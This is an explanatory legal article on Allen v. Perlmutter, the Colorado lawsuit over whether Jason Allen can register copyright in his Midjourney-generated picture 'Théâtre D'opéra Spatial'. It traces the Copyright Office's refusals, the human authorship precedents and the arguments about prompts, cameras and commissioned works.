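# Allen v. Perlmutter and copyright in AI-assisted art

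## The lawsuit and the copyright law behind it

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a lawsuit in the federal trial court for Colorado about whether a person can hold the copyright in a picture that an artificial intelligence program generated from that person's written instructions. The plaintiff, Jason Allen, used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a scene of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in front of a huge round window. The picture won an art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The defendants are the U.S. Copyright Office, which administers copyright law, and its head, Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights. The Office refused three times to register the picture unless Allen gave up his claim to the part that Midjourney generated. Allen wants the judge to overturn that refusal, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges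 Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office asks the judge to uphold the refusal and dismiss the case for good.

Allen typed prompts (text describing what the picture should show) into Midjourney at least 624 times, accepted one of the resulting images (the Midjourney Output), and edited it into the picture he submitted (the Work). The Copyright Office agrees that Allen's own edits deserve protection, and it says in its brief that it has registered thousands of AI-assisted works. The parties dispute who authored the Midjourney Output and whether Allen must exclude it from his claim with a disclaimer, a short statement on the application.

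### What copyright protects and what registration adds

Under the Copyright Act of 1976, American copyright covers "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". It begins as soon as someone fixes the work on paper, on canvas or in a computer file, and gives the owner certain exclusive rights, including the rights to copy and distribute the work. Registration with the Copyright Office does not create the copyright, so Allen has one in the whole picture only if he is its author. If he is, he has had it since 2022.

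Registration is the Office's official record of a copyright claim. The Office examines roughly half a million applications a year. The Act directs the Register to register a claim if the material is copyrightable and the application meets the other legal and formal requirements, and to refuse it if the material is not copyrightable or the claim is invalid for another reason.

Registration mostly helps the owner in court. An owner generally has to register before suing for infringement, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, a website run by the legal team behind an earlier AI copyright case. Courts also presume that a registered copyright is valid and that the facts on the registration certificate, including the author's name, are correct, unless the other side shows otherwise.

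A refused applicant may still sue an infringer, and the court hearing that suit decides for itself whether the work is copyrightable, according to a Pennsylvania federal decision cited in Allen (2024), *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*. Allen instead challenged the refusal directly by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the federal statute that governs how courts review agency decisions.

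Copyright protects expression, the particular form an author gives an idea, and leaves the idea itself free for anyone to use. Anyone may paint Victorian opera singers in space helmets, but the owner of the copyright in such a painting can stop others from copying its particular figures, draperies, light and composition. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a 1989 case about a commissioned sculpture, the Supreme Court said that the author is, as a general rule, the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The Copyright Office relies heavily on that sentence because, in its view, Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney translated them into expression.

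The other limit is originality. The leading case is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), in which the Supreme Court denied copyright to the alphabetical listings in a telephone book. The Court held that the author must have created the work independently, without copying it from somebody else, and that the work must have at least a minimal degree of creativity, which it called a low bar. It also rejected the older notion that hard work alone earns a copyright. Allen's complaint estimates that he spent about 114 hours generating and reviewing images, but after *Feist* those hours can help him only as evidence of creative choices that ended up in the picture.

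*Feist* also limits copyright in a work to the components that are original to the author. A novelist who quotes a page of Shakespeare owns the copyright in the novel but not in that page. This rule causes Allen far more trouble than the creativity test does. In his motion, as quoted by IPWatchdog, he notes that the Office does not accuse him of copying and that nobody could call a prize-winning picture "garden variety". Both points seem right, but neither settles whether the creativity in the Midjourney Output is his.

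### The human authorship requirement

The Copyright Act does not define "author". The Copyright Office has long read the word to mean a human being, a rule lawyers call the human authorship requirement. The Constitution's copyright clause uses the word "Authors", and the Office argues in its brief that Congress has always used the word for people. The first copyright statute, in 1790, tied protection to the author's citizenship or residence, and the 1909 statute allowed "any person" to secure copyright in "his" work.

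*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is the court decision that applied the human authorship requirement to AI. In 2018, Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture of train tracks running into a portal framed by green and purple plants. He named the "Creativity Machine", a program he had built, as the author. The Copyright Office refused in 2019 and issued its final refusal in 2022, according to PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026). *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright* recounts that when Thaler asked the Office to reconsider, he conceded that the picture lacked traditional human authorship but argued that the requirement was unconstitutional and had no support in statute or case law.

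Thaler lost at every stage. In August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the federal trial court in Washington called human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright". In March 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit affirmed. It held that a work qualifies for copyright only if a person authored it "in the first instance". On March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The D.C. Circuit based its decision on the wording of the copyright statute and did not need to address what machines can create. Several provisions make little sense if the author is a program rather than a person. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a term that cannot be calculated for a machine. When an author dies, certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. An application to register a copyright must give the author's nationality or domicile.

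The Artificial Inventor Project, which sides with Thaler, counters that nothing in the Act requires a human creator, that the law has treated corporations as authors for more than a century, and that the Office based its policy on passing remarks in cases that predate creative AI. The point about corporations is the strongest of these, but it is still weak. When a company counts as the author of an employee's drawing, a human still drew it, and the court's phrase "in the first instance" allows for that arrangement.

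Other appeals courts had already ruled on works attributed to nonhuman sources. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit denied copyright to a wildflower garden because it owed its form to the forces of nature. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), which concerned a book that its readers credited to celestial beings, the Ninth Circuit said that copyright does not exist to protect the creations of divine beings, but it upheld the copyright because people had selected and arranged the revelations. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a monkey that had photographed itself could not sue under the Copyright Act, whose references to marriage and heirs imply humanity.

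None of these decisions binds the judge in Colorado. Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, and the appellate rulings the Office cites for the human authorship requirement come from the Seventh, Ninth and D.C. Circuits. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Thaler* adds no support, since the Court turns away most petitions without deciding who was right. Still, every court that has considered the requirement has accepted it, and a judge would need a good reason to be the first to reject it. Allen says in a footnote to his motion that the Act contains no such requirement. He would probably be unwise to rely heavily on that point, and he doesn't have to, because his main argument is that he is the human author.

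### What Thaler left open

Thaler's concession simplified and narrowed his case. In the text reproduced in CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a legal casebook chapter, Judge Howell described the sole issue as whether a work generated "entirely by an artificial system absent human involvement" could have copyright. She wrote of technology operating without "any guiding human hand". On appeal, Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the D.C. Circuit did not rule on that argument because he had failed to preserve it before the Office.

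*Thaler* established who can be an author, but not what a person working with a machine has to do to become one. The law firm Munck Wilson writes in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* that Allen's case will address this gap, which concerns AI-generated works whose applicants name a human author and point to a human contribution. Allen put his own name on the application, and he is in effect claiming to have provided the human guidance that was missing from Thaler's case. In his motion he claims "a very high degree of direct creative involvement" in generating the image, and in his complaint he compares himself to a film director who sends a cameraman back for take after take.

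The Office accepts all of *Thaler* and still opposes Allen. It agrees that he was creative, but argues that his creativity went into prompting and choosing, while Midjourney determined the visual details that copyright would protect. On that view, the Midjourney Output has no human author, just like Thaler's image of train tracks, even though a person worked on it for weeks. Allen can also accept *Thaler* and argue that a human authored the work "in the first instance" because he directed it. The two sides disagree on a factual question, how much of the image the prompts controlled, and a legal one, how much control authorship requires.

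### The course of the case

Allen filed his complaint on September 26, 2024 and demanded a jury. Docket entries on PacerMonitor, a service that republishes federal court records, describe the next several months of procedure. In January 2025 the Office asked the court to move the case to its special track for appeals from agency decisions. Allen objected, arguing in part that he needed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Judge S. Kato Crews sided with the Office on January 30. He noted that courts reviewing an agency's decision typically look only at the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided, but he did not rule out discovery. The Office filed that record on February 27.

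In March, Judge Robert Blackburn, who was managing the case on the special track, concluded that the discovery dispute was too entangled with the merits for him to resolve. He sent the case back for random assignment. It went first to Magistrate Judge Scott Varholak and is now before Judge William J. Martínez.

Law360's news page *Allen v. Perlmutter* reported on April 7, 2025 that Allen's attorney had asked to withdraw because he had not been able to pay all of his legal bills. The court refused, finding that she had not shown good cause. By April 15, Allen had a new attorney, who also represents Thaler. The two cases have the same defendant but rest on different theories. The attorney had argued in Thaler's case that copyright does not require a human author, but in Allen's case mainly has to show that the work had one.

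On August 25, 2025, Allen moved for summary judgment (docket no. 41), asking the judge to decide the case without a trial and arguing that no genuinely disputed fact would affect the outcome. In the motion, he compared Midjourney to cameras and cellphones, tools whose users get copyright in what they make. On September 3, law professor Edward Lee filed an amicus brief, a brief from a non-party who wants to inform the court, in support of Allen.

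On January 16, 2026, the Office opposed Allen's motion and made its own cross-motion in a single document (Dkt. 57), so both sides now want a decision without a trial. The Office accepted 13 of Allen's 21 numbered statements of fact for the purposes of the motion. It objected to the other eight as argumentative or inaccurate, and argued that he would lose even if all of them were true. The parties therefore agree on most of what happened, but disagree about how to describe it and how the law applies to it. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, Allen filed his last brief, which replied to the Office and opposed its cross-motion, on February 27, 2026.

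The cross-motions appear to be still pending in December 2026, although the court may have issued an order that drew no press coverage. *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, a case tracker by the law firm McBrayer, lists the briefing as complete and predicts a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Law360's page showed neither a hearing nor a ruling as of June 2026, and no news of either has surfaced since.

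### The dispute over the Register's office

While Allen's case was pending, Perlmutter, its lead defendant, was fighting a separate lawsuit over her job. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress. On May 8, 2025, President Donald Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and later named Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, as acting Librarian. On May 9, the Office released an early version of a report on artificial intelligence, with recommendations that Trump allegedly disagreed with. The next day, the White House emailed Perlmutter to say that she was fired, "effective immediately", according to SCOTUSblog.

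Perlmutter sued. Judge Timothy Kelly in Washington refused to put her back in office while the case went on, but the D.C. Circuit temporarily reinstated her in September 2025 by two votes to one, and the full appeals court declined to reconsider, SCOTUSblog reported. The administration took the matter to the Supreme Court that October. The justices left the request pending for eight months, then denied it on June 30, 2026, after ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*, two cases about the president's power to fire officials, according to *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (Mount, 2026).

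That order kept Perlmutter in her post without deciding whether the president had the power to remove her. Two days later, Reid (2026), in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, noted that Judge Kelly had asked both sides for further briefs on the merits. The administration has since urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her while the litigation continues, arguing that the Supreme Court's protection of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, does not extend to Perlmutter, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. No decision in the administration's favor has been reported, so Perlmutter appears to still be the Register as of December 2026.

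Her departure would not end Allen's case. He sued both the Office and her in her official capacity, so under the federal rules a successor would replace her as defendant. A new Register might view prompted images more or less favorably, but Judge Martínez is reviewing the final refusal that the Office issued on September 5, 2023.

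## How the picture was made and why registration was refused

Most of what the parties know about how "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" was made comes from Allen. He described his process to a Copyright Office examiner in the fall of 2022 and again, at greater length, in the complaint he filed two years later. The two accounts agree on the main steps, which the Office accepts in its court papers, but differ on some smaller points, a few of which matter.

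### From prompts to a finished picture

Allen says in his complaint that he began with the scene in mind and typed instructions for it into version 2 of Midjourney. After about a minute, the program returned a two-by-two grid of candidate images. Allen studied them to see which of his instructions had worked, and found that some things he had asked for were missing. He reworded, cut or added to the prompt, put more emphasis on whatever was missing, and ran it again.

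Allen told the examiner that he had entered "numerous revisions and text prompts at least 624 times", according to the law firm Reed Smith. At four images a round, that makes about 2,500 images. His wording could mean 624 different prompts or a smaller number that he kept adjusting, but in the complaint he calls them 624 prompts. The Copyright Office has not challenged the figure, and its argument would be the same if the true number were 300 or 900.

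When Allen found an image he liked, he used Midjourney's "variations" feature to generate four new images similar to it in overall style and composition. He then picked one image, the Midjourney Output. His attorney told the examiner that Allen had "accepted" it in the sense that he was aesthetically attracted to it, found it similar to what he had intended, and wanted to develop it further. In the complaint, Allen says he was "somewhat satisfied" with the last set of four. These descriptions are more modest than his claim elsewhere in the complaint that he gave Midjourney his "exact specifications", and they suggest that the image came close to what he had pictured but did not match it.

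Allen then raised the image's resolution with Midjourney's built-in upscaler, retouched it in Adobe Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI, a separate AI program that makes images larger and clearer. The U.S. Copyright Office gives this order in its brief, based on what Allen told the examiner, but in the complaint Gigapixel comes before Photoshop.

The order matters little to the copyright question, but what Allen did in Photoshop could matter a great deal. He told the examiner that he used the program to "beautify and adjust various cosmetic details/flaws/artifacts", but in the complaint he says he used it to "add additional elements". Retouching flaws would probably give him a narrower copyright than painting in new figures or objects. The Office calls his revisions modest and notes that the subjects, poses, composition and lighting are nearly identical in the Midjourney Output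 and the finished Work.

Allen finalized three pictures, liked this one best, and applied to register it.

### The time estimate

In his complaint, Allen calculates that the prompting took 114.4 hours, or nearly three working weeks. He allows one minute for Midjourney to generate each of 624 sets of images, which comes to 624 minutes. He says he spent between 5 and 15 minutes reviewing each set and deciding what to change, and he uses 10 minutes as the average, which adds 6,240 minutes.

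The 114-hour figure is a reconstruction, not a log, and it depends heavily on the average review time per round. At 5 minutes per round the total would be about 62 hours, and at 15 minutes about 166. Allen also leaves out the time he spent writing prompts, taking breaks to come back with fresh eyes, and doing all the editing that followed, so the true total could well be higher.

Allen says the 624 rounds are proof of intention as well as effort, because he had a specific image in mind and would have kept revising until Midjourney produced it. That may be true, but the 114 hours he spent don't prove it, since he could have spent just as long waiting for a picture he liked.

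### The undisclosed prompts

The examiner asked Allen for the specific text of his prompts. Allen declined and supplied what he called "a generalization and description of the type of prompts used". By this account, his prompts covered the overall subject, type of scene, genre, tone, how lifelike the image should be, use of color, composition, style or era, and how to "finish" the piece. He also said he had set various parameters, which are optional Midjourney settings, but he did not say which ones. Midjourney's documentation lists image proportions and rendering quality among the basic settings.

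The Office stresses in its brief that Allen did not claim to have specified the number of people, the colors of particular dresses, what should be in the background, or where the light should come from.

Allen is more specific in his complaint, where he says he set the stage in a grand theater, with an audience watching intently and a large circular window opening onto the world outside. In one passage the women are performing opera on a stage, but in two others they are staring through a portal in the center of the hall. One picture could perhaps fit both descriptions. Still, they don't show which details Allen typed into Midjourney and which he described afterward while looking at the finished picture.

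According to Reed Smith, the Review Board, which decides final appeals within the Copyright Office, recorded that Allen withheld his prompts as confidential. He gives other reasons in his complaint. The Office had never said what kind of prompt would satisfy it, so he feared that an examiner could hold either the number or the complexity of his prompts against him. He also expected the Office to dismiss them as mere ideas. He compared disclosing them to explaining a magic trick, which seems "far less impressive" once people know how it works, and objected that the Office doesn't ask painters for a video of themselves painting.

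Allen was right to expect that the Copyright Office would treat his prompts as ideas, since it does so in its brief without having read them. The comparison with painters is weaker, because people don't usually doubt that the brushwork in a painting is the painter's, whereas the dispute here is about which parts of the picture came from Allen.

Withholding the prompts probably hurt Allen. If his final prompt had specified the round window, the placement of the figures and the direction of the light, it would have been his best evidence. The Office says that even a very detailed prompt would have left major elements to Midjourney, so disclosure might not have changed the result. But Allen now has to argue that he controlled the image without showing the prompts he used, and because they are not in the administrative record, it may be too late to add them.

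### The State Fair prize

On August 29, 2022, the picture won first place in the digital art category of the Colorado State Fair's fine art competition. Allen had entered three space-opera pictures, printed on canvas, in the division for "emerging artists", which was open to students and amateurs. The category had 18 images by 11 people, and the prize was $300.

Allen disclosed when he entered that he had used Midjourney. The category's two judges later said they had not known Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the top prize anyway. The fair defined digital art as work that uses digital technology in its creation or presentation, so Allen seems to have followed the rules. From 2023, the fair required entrants to disclose any use of AI.

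The prize has almost no legal weight, because the Copyright Office does not consider artistic merit when it examines a work. It affected the case mainly through publicity, since the win angered many artists and drew national news coverage that reached the Copyright Office.

### The examiner's questions

Allen applied to register the picture on September 21, 2022, about three weeks after the win. He named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office did not issue its AI Registration Guidance, which covers works that contain AI-generated material, until March 2023. Allen argues in his complaint that applicants had no duty to disclose their tools. He does not seem to have been hiding his use of Midjourney, since he had told the fair about it and it was national news.

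The examiner, who knew about Midjourney from the publicity, first asked Allen to describe how he had used the program and to provide his prompts. After receiving a general description, the examiner asked for the picture as Allen had accepted it from Midjourney and as it looked after his visual edits. Allen's attorney uploaded the Midjourney version and explained the edits.

The examiner then said that the AI-generated content was not copyrightable, but that the final picture showed Allen had "added new creative authorship" to it. The Office would consider registering the Work if Allen limited his claim to what he had created directly. According to the complaint, the examiner also indicated that Allen might be able to register the prompts by themselves. That would have protected the text but not the picture, and Allen says he has never wanted copyright in the prompts. He declined to limit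 his claim and argued that Midjourney was a tool.

Allen complains that the publicity prejudiced the examiner, who he suspects wanted to punish him for using a technology the Office found distasteful. The publicity did affect the application. Allen says that examiners often can't tell whether an artist used AI, so without the news stories the Office might well have registered the picture in full. But that registration might not have lasted. The Office registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, before discovering that Midjourney had generated the images. It then began proceedings to cancel the registration and issued a narrower one that covered Kashtanova's text and arrangement but not the images.

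### The first refusal, December 2022

The Office refused registration on December 13, 2022. As quoted in Allen's complaint, the examiner wrote that all of the pictorial content was attributable to the AI and that Allen "did not paint, sketch, color, or otherwise fix any of the deposit" (the copy of the picture he had submitted). The examiner also rejected the argument that Allen's responsibility for the AI's results made him an author, and said that only human authorship should be "deposited and claimed" and that Allen had not limited himself to that.

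This was the weakest of the three refusals. It is hard to reconcile with the examiner's earlier statement that Allen had added new creative authorship to the image, which would mean that not all of the pictorial content came from the AI. The Office also described the contributions of Allen and Midjourney as inextricably merged, which implies that Allen had contributed something.

Allen objects strongly to the words about painting and sketching, and he has a point. Photographers don't paint or sketch either, and the Office now agrees in its brief that an author need not physically create the work. The demand that he deposit only human authorship was also impractical if the examiner meant it literally, because Allen's retouching is part of the AI-generated image and he could hardly have submitted it separately. In the two later refusals, the Office focused on what he claimed in the application.

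### The second refusal, June 2023

An applicant can twice ask the Office to reconsider a refusal. Allen made his first request on January 24, 2023. He argued that the examiner had misapplied the human authorship requirement, that copyright depends on the origin of the idea expressed, and that the Office should treat AI like any other artist's tool. He also objected to the influence of the State Fair publicity and made several public policy arguments. In March he made the request public and started an online campaign.

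The Office refused again on June 6, 2023, with a fuller explanation. It said that Allen's prompts had given Midjourney "general directions" about subject, genre, style, tone, color and realism, but that he controlled neither how the program interpreted them nor the creation of the image that appeared on his screen. The Office therefore found nothing in the Midjourney Output that it could attribute to him, and it treated the 624 rounds as mere labor.

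The Office now accepted that the Photoshop changes were human authorship, and it found them original enough for Allen to register the picture as a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one. That registration would cover only what he had added. Allen's complaint attributes this finding to the December refusal, but it almost certainly comes from the June letter. The complaint cites page 6 of the "First Refusal" for a related passage, and the December refusal takes up only two pages of the administrative record. The Office found that the Gigapixel AI enlargement, like the Midjourney Output, lacked human authorship.

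By June the Office no longer attributed all of the pictorial content to the AI. It now refused the application because Allen had claimed the entire picture, including material that no human had authored. It also said the application was not in proper form, because it neither limited the claim to his own additions nor excluded the AI-generated material.

The Office's reply about the publicity was that it may examine an author's creative process to find out how much control a human being had. Allen considers this an evasion and cites the instructions in the Compendium, the Office's manual of registration practice, to judge a work by its appearance and ignore the author's intentions, effort and artistic merit. But those instructions are for deciding whether a work is creative enough for copyright. They don't help an examiner determine whether a person or a program created it, which an examiner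 usually can't tell by looking at the picture.

### The Review Board's decision, September 2023

Allen made his second and last request for reconsideration on July 12, 2023. According to Akin Gump's *United States Copyright Office Denies Copyright to Award-Winning Art (Again)* (2023), he argued that the AI-generated content resulted from his "creative input", including hundreds of revisions to his prompts and manual work in image editing software. He also told the Office that the disclaimer requirement was "troubling".

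The Review Board turned Allen down on September 5, 2023. IP Update's *Tragic Ending* (2023) lists its three members, all senior officials of the Office, as General Counsel S. Wilson, Associate Register M. Strong and Assistant General Counsel J. Rubel. They found that the Work contained more than a de minimis (trivial) amount of AI-generated content, and that Allen had to disclaim that content. Because he would not, the Office could not register the Work "as submitted".

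The Board based this conclusion on a comparison of the two images and an analysis of Midjourney. From the comparison, it found that the Midjourney Output "remains in substantial form in the final Work". The Board said that future cases might be closer, but that the importance of the AI-generated material was apparent in this one.

The Board's analysis of Midjourney went further than the June letter. The Board used the company's public documentation as well as Allen's description, and concluded that his "sole contribution" to the Midjourney Output was entering the text prompt that produced it. The rest of the process depended on how Midjourney handled his prompts. The Board said that the program does not treat prompts as direct instructions, and that other factors, such as its training images and the random noise from which it starts each picture, mostly determine the visual details.

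Allen had presented his 624 prompts as a sign of his dedication to one vision, and he notes in the complaint that the record for takes of a single film scene with dialogue is only 148. The Board thought the number was about what one would expect from a program that users can't direct precisely, since they may need hundreds of attempts to get a satisfactory image. The number fits either account, because it shows that Allen was persistent and selective but not whether the 624th prompt determined more of the picture than the first.

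Allen uses part of the decision against the Office. The Board repeated his list of prompt types, including genre, tone, realism, color and era. IPWatchdog reports that in his 2025 motion, Allen presents that passage as the Office's acknowledgment of his contributions. The Board acknowledged that he gave those instructions, but did not accept that they made him the author of the image.

The Board was more cautious about the Photoshop edits than the Office had been three months earlier, when it found them sufficient in its June letter. The Board said that if Allen agreed to disclaim the AI-generated material, he could apply again and argue that his changes were authorship that copyright protects. The Office's lawyers don't seem entirely settled on this either, since on one page of their brief they write that Allen "likely" could have registered the Work with a disclaimer, and then that the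 Office "would have" issued a certificate.

In June the Office listed the enlargement with Gigapixel AI among the things Allen could not claim, and Allen responded in his second request that the Office had misunderstood the program. The Board wrote that its decision did not consider his use of Gigapixel, so the refusal now depends only on the Midjourney Output. This helped the Office, because an artist who enlarges a picture with software has a much better argument that the software is only a tool, and a ruling against Gigapixel could have raised doubts about many ordinary digital images.

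Allen says in his complaint that the Office refused registration because the Work "lacks the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim". The Board gave the narrower reason that part of the Work lacked a human author and Allen would not exclude that part. It did not rule that the Work as a whole was ineligible for registration, and it expressly invited him to apply again.

### The facts in dispute

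The Office objects to eight statements of fact, all about the correspondence and the refusals. None of its objections concerns the 624 entries, the choice of the Midjourney Output or the later editing.

Some of the Office's objections are about wording. Allen states as a fact that the Office "erred", and the Office answers that this is a legal conclusion. It also says that he summarized the examiner's offer and the two later refusals without making clear that the Office refused because he would not limit his claim. That objection has some force, because a reader of Allen's version could easily conclude that the Office had rejected everything he did, including the Photoshop work.

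The parties disagree about what happened only with regard to Gigapixel. Allen says in his motion that he corrected the Office's misunderstanding of the program, and that the Board still required him to disclaim the refinements he made with it. The Office denies both statements. It does not explain in its brief why its earlier view of Gigapixel was correct, so Allen may be right about the misunderstanding. But he appears to be wrong about the Board, which had said it was not considering Gigapixel.

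## Whether writing prompts makes a person the author

Allen and the Copyright Office address different questions. In his motion, as quoted by Munck Wilson, Allen asks the judge to decide "whether a work generated by human creativity using AI as a tool is copyrightable". The Office already accepts that such works can be copyrighted, but it asks who authored the Midjourney Output and concludes that nobody did.

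### Allen's argument

Allen reasons that copyright requires originality and a fixed medium. Nobody disputes that his picture is fixed in a computer file, so he infers that the Office found it unoriginal. Such a finding is easy to attack under *Feist*, where the Supreme Court called the required level of creativity "extremely low" and said that a creative spark is enough "no matter how crude, humble, or obvious". Allen objects that the Office saw less originality in his picture than in a directory.

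*Feist* requires that a work show some creativity and that the creativity come from the person who claims the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office refused Allen registration on the second requirement, but he spends about ten pages of his motion on the first. The Office points out in its brief that it never called the Work, or even the Midjourney Output, insufficiently creative.

Allen's stronger argument rests on the word "author". The Supreme Court has defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and Allen says that this describes him. The picture would not exist without him. He had a scene in mind, specified its colors, style and era in words, and kept revising until Midjourney produced something close to it.

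Causing a picture to exist can't be enough to make someone its author. Kaiser, Song and Frankel (2025) recount in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* that when Thaler's lawyer made a similar claim before the D.C. Circuit, the judges responded with a hypothetical about a printer that jams and accidentally smears the ink. Whoever pressed the print button caused the smear but made no creative choice about it. Allen did make creative choices, so his position is much stronger, but he still has to connect those choices to what appears in the picture. At one point in his motion he claims only that "at least some" of the Work reflects his decisions. If he can show no more than that, his copyright covers only that part of the Work.

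Allen is also right that a machine's involvement does not defeat authorship and that an author need not physically make the work, but these points don't help him much because the Office agrees with both. He further argues that the Copyright Act doesn't limit the tools an author may use, and that Congress wanted to encourage new technology and the spread of new works, so the Office should not read a restriction on AI into the Act. The Office replies that it applies the same rule to every medium. By its reasoning, Allen's claim would also fail if he had sent his instructions to a painter.

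Allen's constitutional argument is his weakest. He says the Copyright Office is denying him a constitutional right to own the work, but the copyright clause gives Congress the power to protect authors and does not itself give them any rights.

Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, told the court it is the first federal court to review the Copyright Office's test of authorship for a work made by prompting an image generator. Lee concludes from the constitutional and legislative history that the Office's refusal to register Allen's work contradicts both the statute and Supreme Court precedent. Lee also argues that the refusal dismisses copyright law's tradition of accommodating "new technologies—and new methods for people to create". That tradition is a good reason for the judge to avoid any rule that excludes AI as such, but it is less help in deciding how specific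 a person's instructions must be before the result belongs to that person.

### Ideas, expression and commissioned works

The Office's main answer is that prompts convey ideas. It applies this to every type of prompt on Allen's list, including color and composition. "Renaissance art" names a style that many different paintings could share. In its AI Registration Guidance, the Office gave the example of asking a program for a poem about copyright law in the style of William Shakespeare. The result might well sound like Shakespeare, but the program would determine the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

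Allen wrote that he had "refined this idea over 600 times to engineer the prompt". This somewhat helps the Office, which quotes the sentence as an admission, perhaps an unintended one. People use the word "idea" loosely, so the judge probably shouldn't give the statement much weight.

According to Allen, the Office's examiner suggested in 2022 that he might be able to register his prompts as text. This creates a difficulty for the Office, because a text can have copyright only if it contains expression, so a prompt can contain more than ideas. The Office could answer that the expression in a prompt lies in its wording, none of which appears in the picture. That answer works better for a prompt that names a genre and a mood than for one that specifies where each figure stands and where the light comes from, because a picture that followed the more detailed prompt would contain the prompt writer's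 choices.

The Office argues that describing a work does not make someone its author, relying on disputes between people who commissioned works and the people they hired. In *CCNV v. Reid*, the Community for Creative Non-Violence commissioned the sculptor Earl Reid to make a modern Nativity scene, and both later claimed the copyright. The case was mainly about employment, since the law treats an employer as the author of what its employees make on the job. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Reid was an independent contractor, so the group could not be the author in that way. It sent back the question of joint authorship, and the trial court decided in 1991 that Reid was the sole author, according to Battat (2026) in *A ‘Slippery Business’*, a law review note about Allen's case.

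The sentence the Office relies on most, that the author is the person who translates an idea into a fixed expression, comes from this opinion. The Court stated it as a general rule before turning to the employment question. Battat observes that the case bears only tangentially on whether verbal instructions can make someone an author, and that the Court gave no clear answer. The sentence still favors the Office, but it is a weak basis for deciding a dispute about a machine.

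*S.O.S. v. Payday*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in the same year, is closer to prompting. A woman told a team of programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code and knew no programming language. The court held that telling an author "what the commissioned work should do or look like" does not make a person a joint author. The Office sees Allen in the same position. Unlike Allen, who described how a picture should look, she described what software should do, and a function is not expression however precisely someone states it. But the court's wording covers instructions of both kinds.

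*M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990) is harder for Allen to distinguish because the claimant, a home builder, had drawn a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted. He gave the sketch to a contractor and approved the finished drawings. The Eleventh Circuit held that the sketch conveyed ideas and that the builder was not an author of the drawings. If sketching a layout does not make someone an author, asking for a certain composition in writing probably doesn't either.

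The Ninth and Eleventh Circuit decisions do not bind a court in Colorado. In those cases, as in *CCNV*, the claimant was also competing with a person who had done the detailed work. Allen's best answer is that he has no such competitor.

Instructions can sometimes make a person the author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man assembled a series of maps and had a printing firm combine them into one. The Third Circuit held that he could be the author even though the printer made the finished map, because he had directed the work "in specific detail" and the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The court noted that poets don't have to run the printing press to be authors. It added that whoever carries out the instructions must be doing "rote or mechanical transcription" that doesn't require rethinking the material or improving it by highly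 technical means.

Allen can use *Andrien* to show that he did not need to paint anything himself, but the condition about transcription is a serious obstacle. Andrien's map already existed in pieces, and the printer only had to put them together. Allen's opera singers existed in his mind and in a few lines of text, so Midjourney had to supply their postures and the folds of their dresses. Judging by his own description of his prompts, Allen is closer to the builder with the thumbnail sketch than to Andrien.

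### The comparison with a camera

Allen's preferred precedent is *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, in which the Supreme Court first considered whether a photograph can have an author. Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a portrait of Oscar Wilde in January 1882. Burrow-Giles sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies of it, and the trial court awarded Sarony $600 for those copies and the printing plates, according to the Court's opinion. The company argued that a photograph is a mechanical reproduction of whatever is in front of the lens and has no author.

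The Court ruled for Sarony in 1884. It held that Congress may protect photographs so far as they represent the "original intellectual conceptions of the author". It relied on the trial court's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked his expression. The Court left open whether an ordinary photograph, without such preparation, would qualify.

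Allen concludes from *Sarony* that a court should look for "the creative elements an author controlled" and should not refuse protection because of the technology. The Office can accept nearly all of this, but it says that nothing in Allen's account of his prompts is equivalent to posing a sitter or arranging draperies. Allen's use of the word "controlled" also fits awkwardly with his complaint elsewhere that courts have never required photographers to show "sufficient control" over their results.

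Allen also cites a law review article in which Christine Haight Farley writes that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. If so, the author in the leading case on photography worked partly by instructing others. The Office answers that the Court did not consider any assistants. That is right as a matter of precedent, because the Court decided the case on the understanding that Sarony had made the arrangements himself.

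The judge in Colorado has to read *Sarony* in light of *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, a 2008 Tenth Circuit decision that binds him. Meshwerks had built digital models of Toyota vehicles for advertising. The court held that the models had no copyright because they reproduced the shapes of the cars and added nothing original. Then-Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that *Sarony* did not make every photograph copyrightable. A photograph qualifies to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about elements such as pose, positioning, background, lighting and shading, because those elements "owe their origins" to the photographer.

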